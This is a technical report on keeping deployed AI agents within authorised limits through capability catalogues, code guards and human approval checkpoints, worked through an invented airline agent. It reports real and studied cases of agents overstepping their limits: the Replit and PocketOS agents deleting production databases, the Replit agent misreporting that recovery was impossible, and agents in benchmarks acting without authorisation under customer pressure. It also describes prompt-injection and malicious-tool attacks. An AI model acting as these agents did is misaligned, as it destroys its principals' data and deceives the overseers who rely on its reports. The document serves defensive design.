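# Capability catalogues, deterministic guards and human checkpoints for deployed AI agents

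## What the three controls do, and the example agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, but the same model connected to a booking system, a payment service and a mail server can cancel a flight, send money or write to a customer, often without a person checking each step. The organisation that runs the agent, its deployer, has to decide which actions the agent may take and enforce that decision when the model's output conflicts with it.

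Deployers do part of this by choosing a well-trained model and giving it written instructions. Three further controls work from outside the model. A capability catalogue is a maintained record of what the agent can do with its tools, and of the limits, risk, owner and controls for each kind of action. A deterministic guard is code that checks a proposed action against a rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. A human checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person decides.

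### The loop in which an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email itself. The deployer supplies those abilities by writing a description of each tool, including its name and the arguments it accepts, and placing the descriptions in the model's input. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, such as "cancel reservation" with a booking number. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

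OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a coding agent in which each query to the model produces either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, appends the result to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. A customer's simple question may take two turns of this loop, and a long programming task may take several hundred.

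A model's request for an action is only structured data and changes nothing until code executes it. Guards and checkpoints act between the request and its execution, so the deployer has to control the code that runs there. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and directs developers to write the loop themselves when they need human approval or conditional execution. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, and a guard in the deployer's own loop cannot stop those.

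### Why an instruction cannot stop an action

A deployer's rules usually reach the model in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation. The model receives the rules, the customer's messages and the tool results as one input, and a sampling procedure draws the next output from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations. A rule against cancelling used tickets makes such a cancellation less likely, but the model still has the cancellation tool, and if it produces the request anyway, the program will run it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., OpenAI, 2023) states that a model's developer cannot deterministically guarantee the model's behaviour to those who build on it.

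The failure has happened on live systems. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit (Fortune, 2025). He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data by hand.

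Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored an order to wait for human approval. This confession deserves less weight than the headlines gave it because, as Shavit and colleagues had already warned, an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to produce made-up reasoning. Replit's remedies are better evidence of what went wrong. It introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. If a development agent has no access to the production database, it cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces.

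*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how often agents fail when some rules exist only as instructions. It ran agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The airline tools run any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then mark it cancelled, while the rules on fares and flown legs appear only in a document that the model is instructed to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The agent completed 29.6% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 8.0% on all five attempts. A newer model, gpt-5.2, did much better overall, yet the paper's guards still stopped at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs. That count probably includes some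 permitted actions, since an audit on gpt-4o-mini found that one of the four guards was wrong far more often than right.

Pressure from a customer can make an agent break a rule it otherwise follows. *Concordat* (2026) tests a rule that an agent must get an explicit yes before it changes anything. Agents that had the rule only as an instruction never broke it with cooperative customers. When customers pushed, the agent built on Anthropic's Haiku broke it in 29 of 128 runs, and the one built on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 in 13 of 50. When the program withheld the tools that make changes until the customer had agreed, no unconfirmed change went through. The benchmark's own score did not reflect the violations, so a deployer who measured only completed tasks would have missed them. Enforcement also had a drawback, since in several runs the customer kept refusing to give a clear yes and the guarded agent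 handed the conversation to a human.

Warning an agent works somewhat better than instructing it, but does not stop every forbidden call. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which software blocked each forbidden call once, gave the agent the rule and the reason, and told it that the identical call would execute if repeated. The agent repeated the call after nine of the 30 warnings. Eight of the nine repeated calls executed and still broke the rule, and six of those cancelled bookings that did not qualify for cancellation.

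Results from 2026 so far give little support to the idea that better models will follow their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 286 tasks to agents built on four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in a test environment that deliberately blocked nothing. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was practically the same at low and high reasoning effort. On matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures with no attacker (23.5%) than under prompt injection (17.6%), in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that models able to complete over 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks had been completed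 without overstepping in at least one run.

Neither set of figures is an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues developed their tasks from 44 real cases of overstepping, and Cao and colleagues' automatic filter accepted a scenario only when the agent gave in to the temptation in at least two of eight trial runs. The figures do show that being competent at a task does not make an agent restrained.

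A model may also lack the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added the organisation's rules to the system prompt, but not the facts about particular people and records needed to apply them. Violations fell, though inconsistently, and did not disappear. Following the rules more closely would not have prevented the rest, because the model had no way to determine that a rule applied.

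Instructions are still useful. They prevent most violations under calm conditions, which leaves fewer forbidden calls for the other controls to catch.

### Catalogue, guard and checkpoint

The catalogue comes first, because nobody can write a rule for an action they do not know the agent can take. It lists the agent's capabilities, which are kinds of action such as paying money or deleting a record. One tool can have several capabilities. For example, a tool that runs database commands can read, alter and erase data. If Replit had kept a catalogue, an entry for deleting production data would have raised the question of why an agent meant for development could do that. The catalogue does not block actions as the agent takes them, but the deployer can use it to decide which capabilities to remove, which need a guard and which need a human checkpoint.

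The guard acts inside the agent's loop. It receives the proposed tool call, reads whatever records the rule refers to, and returns a verdict: allow, block or hold for a person. An insistent customer can't sway it, because it checks the booking rather than the customer's arguments. It can apply only rules that someone has written as a test on data it can access, and a badly written guard makes the same mistakes consistently. It can let a forbidden action through (a missed violation) or stop a permitted one (a false block).

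Actions that require judgement, or that would do too much damage if the code were wrong, go to the checkpoint. An agent can also ask its user for permission unprompted. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked before finishing, against 21.6% of the others. This is an association, and the tasks in which agents asked may have differed from the rest. The agents asked in only about a third of runs. A checkpoint written into the loop pauses the agent without relying on the model to ask.

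Human reviewers have limited time and make mistakes. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly, and that approval can turn into a "rubber stamp". Psychologists call the tendency to accept a system's proposals unchecked "automation bias". This is the main reason for putting the guard before the checkpoint. The guard settles the cases that code can decide, so reviewers see fewer cases, and only those where their attention can change the outcome.

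### Earlier sources of the ideas

These controls adapt much older principles of computer security. Three of the design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* apply directly to agents. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the powers its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. Cao and colleagues still build on least privilege.

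An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen without these controls. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, which relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The token's permissions were unrestricted, contrary to least privilege, and the service that received the command required no confirmation. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) notes that the agent's instructions had prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A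 guard on the agent's listed tools might not have prevented the deletion either, if the token let the agent bypass those tools.

OpenAI's 2023 paper applied the security principles to agents built on language models. Shavit and colleagues proposed that deployers bar some actions entirely, require human approval for others, such as large irreversible payments, and make agents time out periodically until a person reauthorises them. They offered these as building blocks for agreed practice and left many questions open, including how to decide which actions need approval. They also noted that an agent might get around a hard-coded restriction by sending an email, which it is allowed to do, and persuading the recipient to take the barred action.

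### The airline agent

An invented airline's booking agent serves as the worked example from here on. Customers write to it about their reservations, and it has five tools: read reservation, cancel reservation, change baggage, issue refund and email customer. All five are permissive. The airline's policy consists of four rules:

- **R1.** Cancel a booking only if no leg has been flown and the booking is under 24 hours old or refundable.
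- **R2.** Refunds to one customer total at most $500 a day.
- **R3.** Email only the address on the booking, and never include another customer's data.
- **R4.** Every refund is followed by a confirmation email.

The "and" and the "or" in R1 need care. Written out as logic, the rule is:

cancellation permitted = (no leg flown) AND (age under 24 hours OR refundable)

A non-refundable ticket qualifies two hours after purchase but not three days later, and a refundable ticket stops qualifying once the passenger has flown the outbound leg.

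Suppose a customer with a non-refundable ticket, bought three days ago and unused, asks the agent to cancel it and insists that someone on the telephone has already agreed. The model calls read reservation and receives the record. After two more angry messages, it proposes cancel reservation. If the rules are only in the model's instructions, the tool marks the booking cancelled and returns success, and the airline finds out only if somebody checks the database. If there is a guard for R1, the guard reads the same record, finds that the booking is neither recent nor refundable, and blocks the call. The model receives the reason in place of a result and can explain the rule to the customer.

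Another customer asks for $400 because a delay ruined a holiday. R2 forbids the payment only if the customer has already received more than $100 that day. Earlier refunds may have been made in a conversation the model has never seen, so the guard has to look up the day's refunds. No test on the booking record can determine whether the airline ought to pay, so the airline can have the guard hold such a request for a member of staff. If that person approves, the refund goes out and R4 requires an email, which R3 allows only to the address on the booking.

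R1 to R4 do not mention the change baggage tool, so any baggage change the model proposes will run, including one that gives a passenger free bags the fare does not cover. Fail-safe defaults would block every baggage change until the airline wrote a rule to permit it. The read reservation tool has no rule of its own either, although R3 limits what the agent may do with other people's data after reading it. An airline that worked only from its written policy could easily overlook both tools, because the policy lists what someone thought to forbid and may not cover everything the tools can do.

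## Writing the capability catalogue

A catalogue starts from the agent's tools, so it also covers the two that the airline's written policy has no rule for. It lists every kind of action the agent can carry out, what the airline authorises for each, and what enforces the limit. Programmers and managers both use it, so each entry gives exact argument names and explains plainly what could go wrong.

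### What the agent can do and what it may do

A permissive tool can do more than its deployer wants. The airline's refund tool will pay one customer $4,000 if the agent requests it, while R2 authorises $500 a day. The entry needs both figures, because a reader who saw only the $500 might assume that the tool itself enforced the limit.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, addresses this gap. The organisations in the Forum's working group understood what their agents could do, but struggled to define what authority an agent should have in a particular setting. The Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a separate written authorisation for each workflow in which an agent is used. Each profile has seven sections, which the airline could fill in as follows.

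| Section | What it records | For the airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries, named owner | Handles customers' own bookings, not complaints about staff |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, classes of data, jurisdictions | Booking database, payment service, mail server; passengers' personal data |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions; a checkpoint and approver for each action with serious effects | Refunds are conditional on R2 |
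| D. Controls and enforcement | The mechanisms that enforce Section C | A guard on the refund tool |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests to pass before release or before the agent gains authority | Results of the guard tests |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live records, incidents, versions | A log of every refund |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates, events that trigger a new review | The signature of the manager responsible for refunds |

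Of the completion tests the Forum attaches to each section, the one for Section D is the most useful to a deployer. The design is complete only when every authority boundary in Section C has a defined technical enforcement point and no critical boundary depends solely on AI-based oversight. R1 and R2 pass once the airline puts guards on the cancellation and refund tools. R3 passes in part, since code can compare an email's recipient with the address on the booking but cannot easily recognise another customer's data in free text. R4 fails at first, because a guard that only inspects proposed calls cannot catch an email the agent forgets to send.

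The Forum drew the playbook from workshops and interviews, and it does not report whether organisations with profiles have fewer incidents. Still, a limit with no enforcement point is only an instruction, so the Section D test is worth adopting.

Model cards, system cards and agent cards resemble a capability catalogue. A model card records a model's characteristics, training data, test results and known limitations. A system card covers the application built around a model, with its risks and mitigations, and an agent card covers an agent's components, tools, memory and interfaces. All three describe a product, but none specifies how much authority a particular customer has given it. Two airlines could buy the same agent, receive the same agent card and set different refund limits. The agent card is a good source for the technical half of a catalogue, but the deployer has to add the authority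 it has given the agent.

### What each field is for

An entry begins with a name and a version. The name should be an action and its object, such as "issue refund" rather than "payments tool". The version identifies the release of the tool that the entry describes, because a supplier's update can make every other field wrong without changing the name.

The entry then identifies the tool and its input schema, which is the formal list of arguments the tool accepts, with the type and permitted values of each. A guard finds a refund's amount by looking up an argument by name, so its programmer needs the exact spelling. Also, if the schema requires a positive number, ordinary validation code rejects a refund of minus $200 before any policy rule applies. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a registry that stores validation rules beside the schema. Neither the schema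 nor these rules can express R2, which depends on what the airline has already paid that day.

Under resources and data, the author lists the databases, accounts and classes of information that the action touches. The list should cover everything the tool's credentials can reach, not just what its stated purpose requires. If the baggage tool logs in to the booking database with an account that can also change fares, fares belong in the entry. The guard's author can also use this field to see which records the guard could consult.

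Side effects are whatever the action changes outside the conversation. Cancelling a reservation marks the booking as cancelled and releases the seat, which another customer may buy within minutes. Reading a reservation changes nothing in the database, but it copies personal data into the model's input, and the agent could then put that data in an email.

A precondition, such as R1, must hold before the action runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. For example, after a cancellation, the booking must have the status "cancelled" and the refund must have its confirmation email. A program that checks the postcondition after each call can detect some of the silent failures that Reddy and colleagues measured.

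The next field records whether the airline can undo the action, how, and for how long. The airline can reverse a cancellation until someone buys the seat, but it cannot recall an email. In the Replit incident, a recorded recovery procedure would have let Jason Lemkin immediately check the agent's false claim about the rollback. The Forum asks for stricter limits on irreversible actions, and its register of consequential events includes a place to record reversibility.

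Limits apply both to single calls and to series of calls. A cap of $500 on each refund would let the agent pay one customer $60 ten times in an afternoon, so R2 needs a running total. Sharma and Shah's design includes permitted ranges for arguments, time windows when a capability is valid, and quotas on how often the agent may use a tool. Quotas also contain an agent stuck in a loop, whose repeated calls can run up a large bill even if each one is harmless.

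A risk level summarises the preceding fields in one word, and the entry should give the reason for it in a sentence. The level can depend on where the agent runs. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot manifest whose final field marks a capability as usable only in simulation, allowed on a real robot, or subject to approval. A software agent needs the same distinction between a test database and a live one.

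The deployer uses the risk level and the other fields to choose a verdict of allow, block or hold for a person. The next section covers how to choose. The Forum's word "conditional" is too loose here, because the checkpoint in its playbook can be either a person or program code. Qin and colleagues add a verdict, "modify", under which the control layer changes an action to fit the policy. A deployer who uses "modify" has to report the change to the agent. Otherwise a guard might cut a $700 refund to $500 while the agent promises the customer $700.

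The owner is a named person who is accountable for the capability and approves changes to it. For refunds, this should be whoever is responsible for refunds at the airline, not the engineer who connected the tool. The logging field specifies what to record about each call. The Forum's standard requires that an investigator can reconstruct which tools and sources the agent used, what checkpoint occurred, who approved the action and what followed. The log should also include blocked calls, because without them nobody can count false blocks.

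### How four published designs compare

Besides the Forum's profile, three technical designs cover parts of this list. Sharma and Shah's registry is one component of a proposed architecture that treats tool calls much as an operating system treats a program's requests for files or memory. Qin and colleagues define what they call a capability package as a tuple:

capability = (name, interface, preconditions, postconditions, permissions, risk, rollback, environment profile)

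*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies Android's approach, in which an app declares the permissions it needs, to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, called servers, that supply tools. Each server comes with a manifest containing a short description and a list of permissions from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, running system commands, making network connections or using the camera. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each permission, for example by limiting file reading to one directory or network access to one or more named addresses. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges and receives only those that both the manifest and the user allow.

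| Field | Sharma and Shah | Qin and colleagues | Bühler and colleagues | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Both | Name | Description of the server | Identity (A), version history (F) |
| Tool and input schema | Schema and validation rules | Interface | None | List of tools (B) |
| Resources and data | Resource scopes | Permissions | Directories, addresses, variables | Systems and classes of data (B) |
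| Side effects | Classification | Expected outcomes | Implied by the permission | Consequential events (C) |
| Pre- and postconditions | Both | Both | None | None for single calls |
| Undo | None | Rollback | None | Reversibility (C) |
| Limits | Argument ranges, quotas, time windows | Through preconditions | Through narrowed permissions | Spending and usage limits (C) |
| Risk level | None | Yes | None | Risk tier (E) |
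| Verdict | Approval flag, deny by default | Environment profile | Deny anything unlisted | Permitted, conditional, prohibited (C) |
| Owner | None | None | None | Yes (A, G) |
| Logging | Audit requirements | In a separate layer | None | Yes (D, F) |

The three technical designs have no field for an owner. The Forum's profile has one, but it has no place for a tool's arguments. A deployer who adopted only one kind would therefore lack information it needed during an incident. With the Forum's profile, for example, the airline would know whom to call but not which argument the guard should have checked.

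The evidence behind the designs also differs. Sharma and Shah present a reference architecture, and Qin and colleagues evaluated their design only in simulation. Bühler and colleagues ran AgentBound against real and constructed malicious servers. In one test, a server tried to steal a private login key. It succeeded when it ran without restrictions. When the researchers cut off its network access, it could read the key but not send it, and under full confinement it could not read the key. AgentBound added only a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and under a millisecond per operation afterwards.

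AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within a granted permission. One malicious server's tool description instructed the agent to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different address. The container let the transfer through because it was a call to a permitted service. The airline would have the same problem with a permission to "connect to the payment service", which covers both a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund. Broad permissions are a sensible outer boundary, but R2 also needs limits on arguments.

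### Tools or capabilities as the unit

A catalogue can have one entry per tool or one per capability. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, make the case for capabilities. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and is meant for central teams that oversee many agents. It defines capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute with its tools and resources, and sorts them into three categories:

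- Cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools.
- Interaction capabilities include conversation, official communication, business transactions, internet search and controlling a computer's screen and mouse.
- Operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for listing capabilities rather than tools. First, tools are so numerous and varied that controls written for each one would soon be obsolete and inconsistent. Many search services do the same job, for example, while one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can both read and change code. Second, listing capabilities lets an organisation apply more scrutiny to systems that can do more. Third, people without technical training can understand the risk of an action more easily than the risk of a piece of software.

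In two invented examples, a research assistant with three capabilities has 38 risks from the framework's register, and a coding agent with seven has 48. The organisation then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and keeps those above a threshold, which leaves 10 for the research assistant and 25 for the coding agent. More risks remain for the coding agent partly because its owner set a lower threshold for likelihood, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge.

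These reasons are good for a central team comparing fifty agents, but weaker for a guard, which receives a tool's name and arguments. The framework classifies "issue refund" as a business transaction and "email customer" as official communication. It puts "read reservation" and "change baggage" under one capability, file and data management, which covers creating, reading and changing information. A guard rule at that level could not let the agent read a booking while stopping it from changing one. It also could not express R2, because the categories have no "amount" argument. A guard cannot check planning, which falls in the cognitive category, because planning produces no tool call.

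A practical catalogue has one entry for each kind of action that each tool can perform, labelled with the framework's capability. A tool that runs database commands would have separate entries for reading, altering and erasing. Two payment tools would each have an entry with its own schema, but could share an owner, a risk level and a limit. The shared limit has to count payments through both tools together, or the agent could give a customer $500 through each. Obsolescence is still a concern, and the version field only partly addresses it, because someone has to review the entry when the version changes.

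### Finding capabilities that nobody declared

Khoo and colleagues recommend that developers declare each system's capabilities on a simple form, which a central team then audits. Developers may leave out capabilities they have forgotten, and these omissions matter because a guard's guarantees depend on the list. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can be executed without passing their checks, but the proof assumes that there is only one route to execution and that the rules cover every registered capability. An agent with a forgotten shell or a stray password satisfies neither assumption.

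Inherited credentials are the most common source of trouble. Many MCP servers run as subprocesses of the agent, with the full privileges of the account that started them. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers and found that 79.6% needed to read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. One maintainer asked that the permission name the exact variables, because a server that needs one key should not be able to read the others. A deployer can list every credential that the agent's process can read, including those in files that no tool is meant to open, and then check with the issuing service what each one allows. In the PocketOS incident, this check would have revealed a token with unrestricted permissions before the agent found it.

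A general shell, which runs any command the model writes, has as many capabilities as the account it runs under. A narrower label can conceal this. When Bühler and colleagues let their generator use Android's vocabulary, it reported that some servers needed access to a phone's text messages, camera or location. The researchers found that these servers were sending commands to a connected phone through a debugging tool, and concluded that the servers should declare the ability to run system commands.

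Some shells bypass the guard. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested AgentWarden, a system that inspects the model's output for tool calls before the agent's software can run them. With one agent framework, shell commands returned the host machine's real file listing, but the inspector detected no tool call because the framework ran the commands through a local component. Configuring the framework without the local shell fixed this. Ordinary tools can also reach unexpected resources. In another test, a model tried to read a local file by giving a web-page tool an address beginning with "file://". A catalogue entry that listed "public web pages" as that tool's resource would have been wrong.

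Tools that an agent discovers at run time are harder to list in advance. An agent typically gets a list of tools from each MCP server, and that list can change from day to day. In a "rug pull", a server offers harmless tools until users trust it, then adds malicious instructions to a tool's description. Sharma and Shah propose that a privileged component classify every new tool and assign its scopes and audit rules before the agent can use it. The Forum asks deployers to list each MCP connection with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. A deployer can enforce both by storing the name, description and schema of each approved tool and refusing any tool that no longer matches.

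That comparison does not catch a server that keeps its description but changes its code. One malicious server in the AgentBound tests presented itself as a Google Maps connection but assembled a different network address from character codes when the agent used it. AgentBound stopped it because the container allowed connections only to the real Google Maps address. Deployers can also use confinement to find needs missing from a tool's entry, by running the tool in a test environment with only the listed permissions and checking for errors.

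Software can help with a first draft. Bühler and colleagues had one language model read each server's code and documentation five times, and a second model merge the results into a manifest. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers and report that 80.9% were correct, but about three-quarters of the maintainers never replied, and the figure appears to rest on 21 clear judgements, 17 of them acceptances. In a more demanding check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. This overstates the generator's skill, since a typical server needs only a few permissions and most decisions are easy refusals. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were permissions the generator had left out. An omission is the worse error in a catalogue, so a person should read the code of any tool that handles money or personal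 data.

Capabilities also combine. "Read reservation" and "email customer" are each unremarkable, but together they can send one passenger's itinerary to another. If the airline's agent could pass work to a second agent, the catalogue would have to cover what that one can do as well. The Forum's rule for such chains is that the second agent may use only the permissions that both agents hold:

effective authority = caller's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

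If the booking agent may not change fares, its request for a pricing agent to change one must fail, even though the pricing agent can change fares for other callers. The Forum warns that agents can breach a policy collectively even when each one complies with its own limits.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

A deployer can use the catalogue to decide which tools an agent receives for each task. Sidik and Rokach built AgentWarden for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that offers every tool in every session. An agent asked to summarise a document received 15 tools, including a shell and the ability to start other agents, and used one. AgentWarden classifies the task from the user's first message and selects tools to match. For summaries, it kept four tools, none of them dangerous.

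Across 100 varied tasks, Sidik and Rokach's system cut the average number of tools offered from 13.0 to 4.5. Most of the reduction came from a simple hand-written table of tools for each type of task, which alone cut the number to 5.8. The rest of the system, which they present as their main contribution, is a policy that learns the smallest useful set of tools from past sessions. In production tests, both trained versions of the policy collapsed to offering only a memory-search tool for every task, and the system fell back on the table. The paper is a preprint, and its headline figures do not all agree. It gives the improvement in the share of offered tools that the agent used as 337% in one place and 952% in another, apparently for the same sessions. The paper is most reliable in its case for the hand-written table.

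An agent can call a tool that its instructions don't mention. The model may pick up the tool's name from a web page, an earlier message or its training data, and the call will run if the surrounding program still recognises the name. Sidik and Rokach are therefore wrong, as a matter of security, to write that "An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not know exists," but their own design does not depend on this claim. AgentWarden rewrites the file that tells the agent which tools it has, and separately adds the remaining tools to a list that the software refuses to run. Of these two steps, only the second blocks calls. When Sidik and Rokach removed components one at a time, they concluded that only the check on each call kept dangerous calls from executing. Their figures are not entirely clear on this point, since they still show blocked calls with that check switched off, perhaps because the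 refusal list remained active.

Narrowing the tools also does little against an attacker who needs only the tools that remain. Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden in 949 attack cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. In the banking tasks, the rate was 92.4% in both conditions. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the attack arriving in tool results, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. A more important reason is probably that an attacker who wants money sent needs only the payment tool, which a banking agent must have. The same would be true of the airline's refund tool.

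Hiding tools is still useful because it removes opportunities for mistakes, and in the AgentDojo tests the agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.7%. The airline would have difficulty deciding when to select the tools. A customer may open with a baggage question and ask for a cancellation ten minutes later, so a selection based on the first message would leave the agent unable to help. The airline could let the agent request more tools mid-conversation, provided that the guards apply to those tools too.

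### Two complete entries

The entries below cover the airline's most dangerous tool and the one that looks safest. The details beyond R1 to R4 are the invented airline's own choices. Both verdicts are initial, following the Forum's advice to start with conservative settings and expand an agent's authority as evidence supports it.

| Field | Issue refund | Read reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Issue refund, version 2.1 | Read reservation, version 1.4 |
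| Tool and input schema | `issue_refund`: booking reference; amount in dollars, positive, two decimals; reason code | `read_reservation`: booking reference, six characters |
| What it can do | Pay any amount to the customer on any booking | Return any booking in the database |
| What it may do | Pay one customer up to $500 a day (R2) | No rule in the policy. Provisionally, return bookings of the signed-in customer |
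| Resources and data | Payment account, refund ledger, booking record | Names, email addresses, itineraries and fares of all passengers |
| Side effects | Money leaves the airline; the ledger gains a line | No change to the database; personal data enters the model's input |
| Preconditions | The booking exists; refunds to this customer today plus this amount come to $500 or less | The customer has signed in; the booking belongs to that customer |
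| Postconditions | The ledger shows one payment of the right amount; a confirmation email has gone out (R4) | The record is unchanged |
| Undo | No. The airline can only ask for the money back | The airline cannot withdraw data once the agent has disclosed it |
| Limits | $500 per customer per day across all bookings; one refund in progress per customer | Ten different bookings per conversation |
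| Risk level | High: direct and irreversible financial loss | Medium: exposes personal data that the email tool could send out |
| Initial verdict | Block if a precondition fails; otherwise hold for a member of staff | Allow if the preconditions hold; otherwise block |
| Owner | Head of refunds | Data protection manager |
| Logging | Arguments, the day's total before the call, verdict and rule, approver, payment number, email sent or not | Booking reference, signed-in customer, verdict; not the contents of the record |

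The refund schema deliberately has no argument for the customer. The guard takes the customer from the booking record instead, because a confused or manipulated agent could name a customer who had received nothing that day, and the running total would start from zero. The limit of one refund in progress prevents the guard from checking two requests against the same running total. Suppose a customer has already received $200 and opens two conversations, each asking for $250. If the guard checked both requests at the same moment, each would bring the total to $450 and pass, and the airline would pay out $700.

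The entry for reading a reservation adds more to the written policy than any other in the catalogue. Without the entry's preconditions, the tool would return any passenger's record to an agent that had received or guessed a valid reference. The cap of ten bookings limits the damage if an injected instruction sets the agent to work through a list of references. The provisional restriction to the customer's own bookings will cause some false blocks, for example when a parent has booked through a child's account or an assistant manages an executive's travel. The data protection manager has to decide whether the airline wants to serve these people and, if so, what proof of permission the guard should look for.

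## Deciding which actions run, which are blocked and which wait for a person

The entries for refunds and for reading a reservation each ended with an initial verdict. The airline needs a verdict for every capability, and a fixed procedure for reaching it so that the verdict doesn't depend on which manager filled in the form.

### Three questions for each entry

The airline should first ask whether its policy always forbids the action. If so, it should block the action, preferably by removing the agent's ability to take it rather than by guarding that ability. The airline never wants this agent to change fares, so it should give the baggage tool an account that cannot write to the fare table.

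Fail-safe defaults block any action that no rule mentions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying actions by default in this case and when the people who approve them are unavailable.

If the policy permits the action under some condition, the airline asks whether code can check that condition. Code can check R1 and R2 using the booking record and the refund ledger. The guard blocks calls that fail this check, and staff do not see them.

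A call that passes may still be a mistake. The guard for R1 can establish that a booking qualifies for cancellation, but the customer may have meant another booking or wanted a new date. So the airline's last step is to decide whether the remaining errors are frequent and serious enough to justify a person's time. If they are, the verdict is hold. Otherwise it is allow.

A person can also set limits before the agent starts work. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can access and the most it can transfer. This single decision covers the whole run, and code enforces the limits.

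For the airline, the procedure gives these results. The criteria and the cost test that follow explain the last two columns.

| Capability | What code decides | What can still go wrong | Verdict after the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read reservation | The booking belongs to the signed-in customer | Little, as the record does not change | Allow |
| Cancel reservation | R1 | Wrong booking, or the customer wanted a new date | Hold |
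| Change baggage | A new rule: free bags only up to the fare's allowance | Wrong number of bags, which staff can correct | Allow |
| Issue refund | R2 | The airline did not owe the money | Hold |
| Email customer, fixed template | R3 | Little, as code fills in the template from the booking | Allow |
| Email customer, free text | The recipient, under R3 | Another customer's data in the text | Allow, but hold if the text contains a booking reference or address that is not the customer's |

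### Singapore's criteria for a checkpoint

The first edition of the Singapore framework appeared on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current edition is version 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May and updated on 5 June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework*. It may change again. A minister told Parliament on 7 October that the government was reviewing its frameworks for agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

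IMDA names four kinds of action that should wait for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- outlier behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work;
- whatever the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

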